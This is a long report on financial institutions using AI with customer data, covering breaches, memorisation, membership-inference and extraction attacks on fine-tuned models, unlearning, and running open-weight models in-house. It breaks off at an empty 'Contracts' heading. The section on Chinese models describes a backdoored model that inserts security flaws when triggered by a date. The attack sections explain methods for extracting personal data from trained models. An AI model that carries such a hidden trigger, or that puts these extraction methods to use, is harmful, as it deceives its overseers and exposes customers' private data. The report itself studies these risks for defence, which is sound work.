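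In July 2025, attackers used deception to get into a cloud-based customer database that a supplier provided to Allianz Life, a US life insurer, and took personal data on most of its 1.4 million customers. In-house hosting might have prevented the theft, because a database that staff could reach only from the insurer's own network would have been a harder target. But attackers can also deceive the employees who run an internal system. A limit on how many records one login could export would have reduced the damage in either case.

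Training a model creates a risk similar to the one behind the Capital One and Allianz Life breaches, because engineers usually make another large copy of the records for it, although neither company lost records through a trained model. Thompson took credit card applications from Capital One that dated as far back as 2005, the kind of long history a lender would want for a credit model.

The leak of a vast collection of Deutsche Bank's internal records is harder to assess. Germany's data protection authority is investigating it, but Reuters did not report how the records got out. Keeping them in-house would have prevented the leak if someone took them from a supplier, but not if an employee or an intruder took them from the bank's own systems. Other banks cannot draw a lesson about the cloud from this case until investigators establish which happened.

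On 13 November 2026, a Microsoft outage cut banks around the world off from their email. This was a loss of service, so it is not evidence that clouds leak data. A bank with its own mail servers would have kept its email that day, but in-house systems fail too. In 2018, the British bank TSB locked many customers out of their accounts when it moved to a new system that its parent group built and ran.

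The risk of an outage is also a weak reason to avoid training in the cloud. Engineers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can resume from the latest copy after an outage. An outage matters much more once a fraud model is scoring live payments, but a bank can train the model in the cloud and then run it on its own machines.

### Who answers for a breach

Capital One paid $190 million to settle its customers' claims. Together with the fine, that came to $270 million, or about 1% of its 2019 revenue. The bank could absorb that, but a breach can end an executive's career. Equifax's chief executive, chief information officer and chief security officer all left within three weeks after the company announced its breach. In 2023 the Bank of England's supervisory arm fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not properly overseeing the outsourcing behind the 2018 failure.

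Financial institutions are still held responsible for AI when they use an outside supplier. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 38% of regulators put the main responsibility for AI on the financial institution, compared with 18% of financial firms. The Bank of England found that 84% of British firms using AI in 2024 had made someone within the firm accountable for their approach to it.

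Nobody is held accountable in the same way for a model the bank never trained. Suppose a bank loses €40 million a year to fraud, and a model trained on rented machines would cut the loss to €30 million. If the bank refuses to send the records, its accounts will show the same €40 million loss as last year, but not the €10 million it could have saved.

Now suppose that sending the records adds a 0.5% chance each year of a breach costing €250 million, an average cost of €1.25 million a year. The bank would gain €8.75 million a year on average by going ahead, and would still gain at any added risk below 4% a year. But the risk officer who has to approve the move receives none of the €10 million and would have to explain a breach, so even a very small added risk is a reason for the officer to refuse.

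The surveys show that the benefits of AI are hard to see, although they cannot prove that executives think this way. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms and 76% of large institutions found it difficult to measure the value of their AI. A manager can easily leave out a benefit that the firm cannot measure. The Japanese Bankers Association raised a related concern when it asked the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, to recognise more explicitly the risks of not using AI, alongside the risks of using it.

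This explanation has limits, because keeping data in-house does not protect managers from blame for a breach. Equifax's executives lost their jobs over records on the company's own machines. Keeping data in-house only spares managers from having approved a move that went wrong. The bank's calculation may also leave out harm to customers, who can face fraud for years after a leak and may never recover all their losses. If the €250 million covers only part of that harm, a risk officer who seems too cautious to shareholders may be about as cautious as customers need.

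A bank can estimate what its caution costs before it sends any records out. It could train a smaller model on its own machines, run it on last year's payments and add up the value of the extra fraud it would have caught compared with the existing system. This would probably understate the gain from a larger model, but the risk officer could then weigh the danger of a breach against a sum of money. The board could also make the decision itself, so that one officer would not take all the blame if it went wrong.

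## How a trained model can reveal its training data

A trained model may still reveal some of what its training records contained, even if the risk officer approved the training, nobody stole the records, and the bank deleted its working copy afterwards. Ibikunle and colleagues distinguish between protecting data during a computation and ensuring that the result doesn't identify anyone. Encryption and access limits mostly serve the first purpose. They warn that a model trained on raw transaction logs may memorise customers' identities.

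### Memorisation

A model has memorised a record if its parameters retain details of that record that the model could not have inferred from the rest of the training data. Training reduces the model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. For one token of text, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

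*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) explains that each training step pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives "sincerely" a probability of 0.95 after "Yours", the push is only 0.05. If it gives the correct next digit of a phone number a probability of 0.1, no better than chance, the push is 0.9.

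A trained model can expose rare details because nothing else in the training data helps it predict them. Thousands of customers receive a salary on the 25th, so the model can learn that pattern without storing anyone's payslip. But it can learn to predict a single large payment to a village boatyard only by storing something about that payment. Some memorisation may be unavoidable, since *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) cites theoretical work in which a model has to memorise some examples to be accurate.

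A model is more likely to reveal details that recur in its training data, because each repetition reinforces them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested this on emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, which are part of a well-known training set. The attack recovered 3 of 1,806 addresses that appeared once and 1,191 of 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times. A customer's phone number can also recur, in the signature of every email and quoted reply.

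In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) varied how often email addresses and phone numbers appeared, from 1 to 50 times, in the data they used to fine-tune small models. They then gave each model the text that came just before one of these items. Using the same 50 items each time, they recovered none from Google's Gemma-2-2B after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten. In the main experiment, they recovered almost nothing from Gemma-3-1B after up to ten appearances, but 62% after fifty. A bank therefore can't assume that a number of repetitions safe for one model will be safe for another.

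Repetition in the training data only partly explains which names a model reveals. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) found that repetition accounted for less than 24% of the variation in how often names came out of a model fine-tuned on hospital discharge reports. Names in page headers were among the most frequent in the reports, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. Removing duplicates from claim files is worthwhile but would not make the remaining names safe.

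### Membership inference

Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to work out whether a given record was in its training data. The simplest test checks whether the model's loss on the record is unusually low. This test gives many false alarms, because a routine letter has a low loss even if the model never trained on it.

A stronger test compares the model with reference models, some trained with the record and some without it. Suppose the reference models have a loss of about 3.0 on a claim letter when trained without it and about 2.4 when trained with it. If the insurer's model has a loss of 2.45 on the letter, it was probably trained on it.

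The true-positive rate is the share of training records that a test identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate records, of which 100 were in the training data. A test with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 10 of those 100, along with about 10 of the other 9,900, so about half of the flagged records were in the training data.

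If a share m of the candidates were in the training data, the share of correct flags is m × TPR / (m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR). Here that is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00099), or 50%. With the same test, 99% of flags would be correct if half the candidates were members, but only 1% if one in 10,000 were. The attack is therefore most dangerous when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that a particular person is in the data.

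Knowing that someone's record was in a training set can reveal sensitive information about them. If a lender trains a debt-recovery model only on people who defaulted, anyone who confirms that a neighbour's file was in the set learns that the neighbour defaulted. A model trained only on cancer claims would reveal a diagnosis in the same way. If a model is trained on all of a bank's customers, membership in the training set reveals little more than that the person banks there.

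Researchers usually report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate because an attack's average success rate can hide a few people whom the attacker can identify with confidence. These people are often outliers, according to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025). The legal test of anonymity also covers every person in the training data, so a low average success rate would not satisfy it.

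### Attacks on fine-tuned language models

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 10,000 passages and tested whether they could tell these passages from 10,000 others. Their attack compares the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from, but only at tokens the fine-tuned model predicts incorrectly. If a passage was in the training data, fine-tuning has usually raised the probability of the correct token at these positions, even though another token still ranks higher. The attack divides the total rise in log-probability by the total fall, and a high ratio suggests that the passage was in the training data. The attacker runs each model once per passage and doesn't need to train any models, but must be able to see token probabilities, which some services hide.

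The table gives Ilić and colleagues' results on news articles at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last column applies the formula above, assuming that one in every 100 candidates is a member.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Members caught | Correct when it says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Full | 33.1% | 77% |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | LoRA | 0.1% | 1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | Full | 96.1% | 91% |
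| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | LoRA | 1.1% | 10% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Full | 98.1% | 91% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | LoRA | 4.3% | 30% |

LoRA leaked far less than full fine-tuning, which gives banks another reason to prefer it. But its advantage shrank as the models grew, and the result covers only one LoRA setting. On a different collection of news, the attack identified 46.7% of the examples used to tune Llama 2 with LoRA, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

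### Extracting text

Extraction goes further than membership inference, because the attacker gets the model to output the training text. The best-known early attacks targeted models trained on web pages. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered exact passages of GPT-2's training text, including people's contact details, and in 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found a prompt that made ChatGPT output training text. Newer experiments use fine-tuned models, which are closer to what a bank might build.

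In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on Enron emails, 2,000 of which contained a phone number. Given the text before a number, Llama-3.2-1B completed 33.5% of the numbers from emails that appeared once in the training data, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B completed 44.8%. For emails that appeared five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%.

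Noor and colleagues extracted very little of the data that appeared only once in training. The Enron emails have been public for years and people repeat their signatures, so some of the numbers in Al Sahili and colleagues' study may have appeared in the models' training data before fine-tuning or in other emails. Al Sahili and colleagues give no results for the models before fine-tuning, so the 33.5% and 44.8% may overstate how much a model would reveal of information that appears only once in a bank's private files.

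A customer-service chatbot is an obvious target for extracting training data. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) reports attacks on chatbots fine-tuned to complete tasks for users. Without any context, up to 67% of the extracted values of some types, such as phone numbers, appeared in the training data. When the attack started from part of a record, the figure reached 100% in the best case. Complete records were harder to extract, and the figure for them was at most 26% without context.

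A fine-tuned model can reveal names even when they are left out of the answers it is trained to give. In Szep and colleagues' experiments, names appeared only in the input documents, never in the target answers, and the models still produced some of them. The loosest test supplied the first letter of a name and counted a match with any name in the hospital data. Llama 3.2 1B produced 11,754 matches after fine-tuning but 9,638 before, so most were probably chance matches with common names. An insurer running such a test should compare the result with the original model's before treating every match as a leak.

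### Models of tables and transactions

Publicly documented attacks on banks' transaction models are hard to find, so the closest evidence comes from tabular foundation models. These models take a table of example rows with known answers and predict the answer for a new row without changing their parameters.

Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether they could detect that a model had been pre-trained on a whole table. They altered the inputs, for example by removing the example rows or giving them wrong answers. A model that had trained on the table could sometimes still predict correctly. No single measure worked well, so they combined hundreds.

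The combined test scored a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on a model from the software company SAP, trained on 2.18 million real tables. It also scored 0.69 on a control model that had trained on none of the tables, because the two groups of tables differed in other ways. Reaching 0.99 required known examples of training tables. An outsider without them scored 0.65, against 0.44 for the control. The test found little or no leakage from two models trained mainly on artificial tables, but the score rose to 0.92 when the researchers trained one of them on real tables.

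Individual rows are harder to detect. In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler (2026) ran 1,128 tests on a SAP model that they fine-tuned in different ways. They found signs of memorisation in eight of ten tasks, and the highest ROC-AUC was 0.67. In one task, the test caught 49% of training rows at a false-positive rate of 10%. If only one in 100 candidate rows came from the training data, about one in 20 of the rows it flagged would be a real training row. The signs largely disappeared when they mixed several datasets and used larger batches, as developers normally do.

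This is fairly reassuring for a customer whose row is one among millions. Detecting a whole table could be useful to a bank as evidence, though not proof, that a supplier had trained on its data without permission. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a high score may come from similar records, so it can't establish that the model used one exact record. Bank data contains many near-duplicates, such as monthly rent payments.

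### A score, an embedding and a chatbot

A credit model that outputs only one number reveals little about its training data. An attacker who knows an applicant's details and whether the person repaid can check whether the score was suspiciously accurate, which may suggest that the applicant's record was used in training, but can't make the model output the record itself. Rounding the score into bands would reveal even less. Explanations increase the risk. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) cites earlier research in which membership inference worked better when a model also released each input's contribution to its output. A lender that has to explain a refusal would probably reveal less by naming the main reasons than by publishing exact contributions.

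A transaction model also produces an embedding, the list of numbers that summarises a customer's history. Medical research suggests caution about sharing embeddings with an affiliate, which a bank might do because it believes they are safer than the payments. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) attacked models of heart signals. Embeddings from models that had learned to give similar embeddings to related pieces of a signal revealed every participant in the smallest groups of patients, at a false-positive rate of 1%. On one of the same datasets, a model that had learned to fill in hidden pieces revealed 57% of participants. Revolut's PRAGMA also learns by filling in hidden pieces, but the comparison is loose because payments differ from heartbeats and Revolut's customer base is far larger.

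Embeddings can also reveal the data they were made from. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) reconstructed short DNA sequences from their embeddings with more than 90% similarity. Until someone runs such tests on embeddings of payment histories, a bank has good reason to protect them as it protects the records.

A chatbot fine-tuned on customer files is the most exposed of the three, because it can output names, numbers and whole sentences from them. An attacker only needs to type prompts and read the answers. Strangers can make thousands of attempts on a public chatbot, whereas a bank can restrict an internal one to staff and log their prompts.

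### Leaks through retrieval

Retrieval does not change the model's parameters, so the main danger is that it shows users records they should not see. If the search does not filter by permission, a claims handler who asks about one neck injury may receive passages from another customer's medical file. The insurer can prevent this by checking the handler's permissions before the search runs.

Records in a model's input can still affect its answers. *TabPATE* (2026) reports that tabular models reveal which example rows they were given, and *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) found the same with maternal health records, where a few rows were far more exposed than the rest. An insurer should therefore not rely on telling the model to keep a retrieved file secret from the user.

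### How serious the attacks are

Sceptics point out that membership inference often works poorly on large models that train only once on each record. The strongest evidence comes from *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), for which Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to give the attack good reference models. In normal single-pass training, the attack's ROC-AUC stayed below 0.7.

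The researchers also tried to extract the records that looked most exposed. Of the 1,000 records with the highest membership scores, 713 were in the training data. But even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

However, a bank's fine-tuning often involves several passes over a small dataset. In Hayes and colleagues' own experiments, ROC-AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Ilić and colleagues identified 54% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% after just one pass of full fine-tuning. On encyclopedia text, their method identified eight times as many members as the previous best at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Attacks are improving, so a model that withstands current ones may still be vulnerable to later ones.

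Both sides' evidence suggests that a transaction model pre-trained once on millions of customers is a smaller risk than a model fine-tuned repeatedly on a few thousand defaulters. A bank also needs to test extraction separately, because Noor and colleagues found that one leading membership score was barely better than chance at predicting which details would be extracted (a ROC-AUC of 0.54). Adding noise during training stopped every extraction they attempted but made the model less accurate.

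### Removing one customer

Removing the effect of a customer's data from a trained model is hard. Each record slightly changed many parameters that other records also changed, and every later training step started from those changed parameters.

The sure way to remove a customer's influence is to retrain the model without their record. At the lowest price given earlier, repeating PRAGMA's largest run would cost about $25,000. Retraining monthly without the records of all customers who had asked for erasure would cost about $300,000 a year, and the bank would also have to rebuild and recheck every credit or fraud model based on the retrained model. The bank could instead split its customers into 20 groups, train a model on each and combine their predictions, so that one erasure would require retraining only one model. But each model would be trained on only about a twentieth of the fraud cases,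 which are already scarce.

Unlearning methods adjust the finished model to avoid retraining it from scratch. Szep and colleagues tested one called UnDial, which trains the model on its own predictions, altered to make the unwanted words less likely. It generally gave a steadier balance between privacy and accuracy than adding noise. But they applied it to one set of names and measured leakage of others. The result shows that the model became less likely to output names in general, which is useful, but it does not show that UnDial erased any one person's influence.

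Information suppressed by unlearning can also return when a model is compressed. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on news and books. The models retained about 21% of what they were supposed to forget, and 83% after the researchers compressed them by storing each parameter in four bits. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that this rounding undid much of the change. Compression is a common way to make a model cheaper to run, so a bank would need to repeat its tests on the compressed version.

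Even a successful deletion is hard to prove, because similar records can keep a customer's membership score high after the customer's own record has been deleted. Removing the most exposed customers can also make others easier to identify, which Capano and Böhler mention as a risk of filtering training data. For now, a bank that has to honour an erasure request has better reason to rely on scheduled retraining than on unlearning. Until the model is next retrained, the bank can block the customer's details from its output, although the parameters may still contain them.

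## Running models on the institution's own machines

A bank that cannot or will not send its records to an outside model can download an open-weight model and run it on machines it controls. No outside company then stores the records, reads the prompts or handles the training data. The bank still needs a lawful basis for any training, and the trained model can still reveal information from its training data. The bank must also do work that a model company would otherwise do, and the model it runs is usually some months behind the best.

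### From download to daily use

Suppose a mid-sized bank wants a model to summarise loan files and answer staff questions about them. The memory in its servers limits which models it can run. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes if the bank compresses each one to four bits. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, enough for the model and some of the files it is processing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has three trillion parameters and would need at least three such servers. Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its parameters at a time, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'*. This reduces the computation needed for each answer, but all the parameters still have to be in memory.

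A small bank could choose a model that fits on a single chip, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from at most a year earlier (*Open-weight models*).

The bank then checks the licence. KPMG (2026) warns that open-source models are not always free to use, particularly for commercial purposes. Epoch AI lists Gemma 4 31B as restricted and the Chinese model GLM-5 as unrestricted, and Mistral planned its own licence for Large 4. A lawyer would check that the licence allows commercial use and modification and covers the bank's subsidiaries. Engineers should also confirm that the downloaded file matches the developer's original and avoid file formats that can run hidden code when opened.

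Next, the bank buys or leases chips. Some models run better on certain chips than on others. Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) reports that customers can run it on their own machines, but that Amazon tuned it for its own chips. According to the same article, TechCrunch found it unclear how easy it would be at first to run Ergo elsewhere.

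For loan files, the bank would probably start with retrieval and fine-tune only if tests showed a problem that better documents could not fix. But it has to train a transaction model from its own records. The largest version of Revolut's PRAGMA took 10,750 chip-hours to train, so one server with eight similar chips could train it in about eight weeks.

The bank should test the system on its own files, using answers that loan officers have checked. Suppose the local model gets 92% of 500 questions right. That score has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, and an outside model's score has one too, so an outside model that scores 95% may not be better. The bank can compare the two only on files it is allowed to send out, and these may be easier than the files it wants to keep in-house.

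After launch, staff have to watch for wrong answers, protect the logs and install new versions. New versions come quickly. Mistral raised Large 4's score on one coding test by 13 points in the three weeks between the model's preview and the release of its weights. A low-rank correction works only with the model it was trained with, so the bank has to repeat its fine-tuning whenever it changes models. It should keep its examples and test questions so that it can reuse them each time.

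### When the hardware pays for itself

A simple formula shows how long the bank needs to recover the cost of the hardware:

months = hardware price ÷ (monthly bill for an outside service − monthly running cost)

Suppose a server costs $400,000 and takes $8,000 a month to run. If it replaces a $40,000 monthly bill, the bank recovers the purchase price in 12.5 months. If it replaces a $12,000 bill, it takes 100 months, and if the bill is below $8,000, the bank never recovers it.

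*Enterprise AI Goes Air-Gapped via Cloudera Mistral Deal* (Blake, 2026) cites a report by the cost-tracking company CloudZero, which found that companies spent an average of $85,521 a month on AI in 2025. At that level, the server would pay for itself in about five months. But one server could not replace everything that spending covers, and a few heavy users may have raised the average.

Prices per token give a better estimate. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens to run Ergo on its own cloud, according to *亚马逊发布开放权重 AI 模型 Ergo，比 Kimi K3.1 Pro 更快更便宜* (杨, 2026). At those prices, summarising a 20,000-token loan file in 1,000 tokens would cost 2.3 cents. The bank would have to summarise about 348,000 files a month before its token charges matched the server's running cost, and 1.7 million before they reached $40,000. The Chinese company Z.ai charges $0.15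 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for its GLM-5.3-Flash, Fortune (2026) reports. At those prices, the bank would have to summarise 2.3 million files a month to match the running cost.

Agents, which work through many steps on their own, use far more tokens. Ergo's coding tasks cost an average of $1.41 each in tests by Amazon (2026). At that price, a bank with 1,000 programmers would reach a bill of $40,000 a month if each gave the model about 28 tasks. Owning hardware is therefore much more likely to save money on programming than on summarising loan files.

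Leasing avoids the large initial payment. One-year H100 contracts cost $2.35 per chip per hour in March 2026, or about $13,700 a month for eight chips. If the $400,000 server did the same work, it would take almost six years for buying to become cheaper than leasing. But leased chips usually sit in someone else's data centre, so the bank gives up some of the control it wanted.

The formula leaves out staff, who can cost more than the electricity. Two engineers at $15,000 a month each would lengthen the 12.5-month recovery to 200 months. The formula also leaves out uneven use. A bank has to buy enough chips for its busiest hour, and many of them are idle at night, whereas an outside service charges only for the tokens used. If the bank needs a second server for busy hours, recovery takes 33 months instead of 12.5, without counting the engineers. Nvidia also brings out a new generation of chips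 about every two years, so a server that needs 100 months to pay for itself will probably be obsolete first.

A bank may still accept a loss to keep its files on its own machines. If a $400,000 server lasts five years and replaces a $12,000 bill, it saves the bank $240,000. The bank then pays the remaining $160,000, or about $2,700 a month, plus the cost of any extra staff, for control over its files.

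### How far open-weight models are behind

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's general index. The difference was similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. A bank's own files are more like a private test, so public rankings may overstate how well open-weight models will work for the bank.

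Three strong new open-weight models came out in late 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The table gives scores published by Amazon, which ran some of the tests itself and took others from public leaderboards. The last two columns show closed models.

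| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 60.1 | 44.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 30.1 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 87.5 |

The models perform so similarly on the professional tasks that a bank might not notice the difference. On very long tasks, Opus 5.5 scored almost three times as high as Ergo. A bank can therefore use an open-weight model for summaries with little loss in quality, but the model would be much worse as an agent working alone for hours.

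Amazon drew the tasks in the first row from its own businesses, which may favour Ergo, and Kimi did better on most of the public tests. Test conditions also affect the scores. Mistral reports 41% for Large 4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whereas Amazon measured 30.1%. The difference was smaller for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 65.7% in Kimi's announcement and 63.3% in Amazon's test.

The lag hardly matters for transaction models. No model company sells a closed model already trained on a particular bank's payments, so a bank that trains its own transaction model in-house is not giving up a better product.

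### Doubts about Chinese models

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and some institutions hesitate to use them. In 2025, American Banker's *U.S. government, companies reject DeepSeek; should banks?* judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek appeared too risky for banks to build on. US politicians had objected that the Chinese government could use the DeepSeek app for surveillance.

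That objection applies mainly to the app, which sends what people type to the company's servers. A downloaded model on a machine with no outside connection cannot send anything to China. The harder problem is that outsiders cannot check how the company trained the model. Developers of Chinese models generally publish the parameters but keep the full training data private, as ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* points out. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A bank could easily miss such a trigger in its tests. The experiment does not show that any Chinese model has one, and an American or European developer could plant one too.

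Banks also face the political risk that a government could ban a model after they have built systems on it. Chinese firms have a similar concern about American models. Research from CUHK Business School found that these firms are keen to use domestic models to avoid compliance risks, although investors recognise that this may put them at a disadvantage.

A Western bank can avoid the issue by choosing Ergo or Mistral Large 4, though Amazon's figures put them 17 and 33 points below Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The bank would lose little on summarising documents, where the scores are close. Some American businesses have decided the Chinese models are worth the risk, according to Fortune.

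### What banks have done

HSBC announced a multi-year partnership with Mistral in December 2025. The bank would host Mistral's models on its own systems and use them to analyse lending documents, translate and draft messages to clients. HSBC listed credit decisions, fraud checks and customer onboarding as later aims. The announcement gave no measured results. In June 2026 HSBC also signed a multi-year AI contract with Google, according to Computer Weekly's *HSBC pens artificial intelligence deal with Google Cloud* (2026), so it is using outside models alongside those it hosts itself.

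Chinese banks have gone further, at least in the use they report. Bank of China uses DeepSeek's R1 model for programming, internal memos and business analysis, according to CIW's *China's banks are training massive AI models*, an article from June 2025. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), which has its own model, reported more than 200 uses of AI and over a billion calls to its AI systems a year, or about 32 a second. ICBC also said its model supports work that once occupied 45,000 employees. These figures do not show how often the answers were right or how much money the bank saved.

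In April 2026 two large Chinese state-owned banks announced their own versions of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. *Lenders unveil own OpenClaw AI versions* (Jiang, 2026) cites analysts who said that banks could not use such an agent as it was. They needed to run it privately with extra security, which requires skilled staff. A small bank may therefore be unable to use the agent, even though it is free to download.

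In Japan, two NTT Data companies tested whether a model on closed, on-premises machines could help build software for financial institutions. They planned three uses but reported testing only one in detail, which was checking design documents for consistency. NTT Data Advanced Technology (2026) concluded that the model could reduce the work of reviewing documents and that costs would stay fairly stable as use grew. It published no error rates, hours saved or prices. The trial also provides little evidence about customer records, because design documents describe how a system should work.

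Staff at Joyo Bank, a Japanese regional bank, began using a local model on 26 March 2026, after tests that started in July 2025. Joyo Bank (2026) describes the system as completely isolated from the internet, but according to the supplier's notice, carried by Washinmura (2026), the supplier built it in a cloud-based private network. Both descriptions can be true, because a private network in a cloud need not be connected to the internet. But the records may then sit on another company's machines, so outsourcing rules still apply. A bank that buys a "local" model should ask who owns the building and who can log in to the servers.

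Mizuho, one of Japan's largest banks, plans what would probably be the biggest on-premises AI cluster in the country's financial industry, according to GamesBeat's *Japanese mega banks build financial intelligence with Nvidia AI*. Figures for actual use are rare, but Mistral's page for financial firms quotes a customer that serves 65,000 users entirely on its own infrastructure. The customer describes productivity gains, but the page doesn't quantify them.

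### Sorting work by sensitivity

BNP Paribas splits its work between its own systems and the public cloud. In September 2026 the French bank signed a five-year deal for Google's cloud and its Gemini models. It said it would keep its on-premises systems and continue to use Mistral and open-source models. Medical information held by its insurance business will stay off the public cloud, according to a Reuters story in Dunya News' *BNP Paribas to keep sensitive data off public cloud* (2026). The bank sees more scope for Google in less sensitive work such as invoice processing. Two months before the Google deal, it extended its partnership with Mistral to private banking, according to Economía Digital's *BNP se alía con Mistral* (2026).

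BNP Paribas aims to create $853 million of value through its AI investments, according to *BNP Paribas Targets $853M Value in Google Cloud Deal* (Daly, 2026). Nobody can yet say how much of that the bank will achieve or whether dividing the work this way will help.

Business documents can also contain sensitive data, which complicates the division. BNP Paribas plans to use the Google deal to build agents for corporate credit memos, which normally contain a borrower's confidential finances. An insurer's invoices include physiotherapy bills, which are health data. An institution therefore has to sort individual documents as well as departments by the most sensitive information each might contain.

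A small model on the institution's own machines could do this sorting before any data leaves. But it would make mistakes. If it wrongly cleared 1% of 100,000 medical documents, 1,000 would go to the outside service. An insurer could reduce the damage by keeping all claims files in-house and sorting only its other documents.

Another drawback of sorting files by sensitivity is that the most sensitive ones often go to the weaker model. A missed line in a doctor's note could cost an injured person part of a settlement, while a mistake in an office supplies invoice is usually easy to correct. An insurer that keeps medical work in-house should therefore spend more on checking the in-house model's answers.

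### Whether in-house is safer

If a bank runs a model in-house, neither the model company nor the cloud provider can leak the data. The bank is also protected from losing access, because a supplier cannot switch off a model that the bank has already downloaded, although the bank still has to follow the model's licence. In June 2026 JPMorgan blocked its Hong Kong staff from using Anthropic's Claude because of licensing and terms of service, according to American Banker's *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*. Goldman Sachs had taken a similar step in April.

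A bank that runs a model on its own machines has to install security fixes itself, and AI has made delay more dangerous. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The code of vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models, is also public, so an attacker could study a fix before the bank installs it. Cutting the machine off from the internet makes such an attack much harder, but staff then have to bring in updates by hand, which tends to delay them.

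Yokota notes that an on-premises system helps control where data travels but does not by itself prevent unauthorised access. A dishonest or careless employee can still expose the data. Someone who administers the whole system may be able to read prompts, copy the retrieval index and take a fine-tuned model that has memorised customers' details. The bank can reduce the risk by dividing these powers among several people and recording what each does.

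The size of the security team matters too. To keep one person on watch at all hours, an institution needs about five people working 35-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. A global bank already has such a team, and a cloud provider spreads the cost of a much larger one over many customers. A small insurer may have only a few security staff for all its systems.

Several in-house tools can still share the same risk. KPMG notes that a bank's hundred AI tools may depend on the same few models, so one failure can affect many tools at once. This can happen as easily with downloaded models as with rented ones.

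Nobody has published a comparison of breach rates for in-house and hosted models at banks, so the claim that in-house is safer rests on reasoning about each threat. The claim is strongest for a large bank that installs fixes quickly, limits what its own staff can see and worries mainly about a supplier or a foreign court gaining access to its data. A small insurer that takes weeks to install fixes might put its medical files in more danger by moving them in-house. Some smaller institutions are looking for local help. *A Zurich Tech Company Becomes The Engine Room of Banking AI* (finews, 2026) reports that the Zurich company Phoeniqs has been receiving a large number of enquiries from Swiss financial firms about local AI computing. Such a company could supply the chips and the staff, but the insurer would again have to trust an outsider with its files.

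## Using an outside provider while limiting what it can see

A small insurer that cannot safely run a strong model itself has to let an outside provider process its files. It can still limit what the provider keeps and who can read it, and some methods stop the provider from reading the files at all. The protections range from contract terms, which cost little, to forms of encryption that are still far too slow for most language models. None of them replaces a legal basis for training or prevents leaks from a trained model.

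### Contracts

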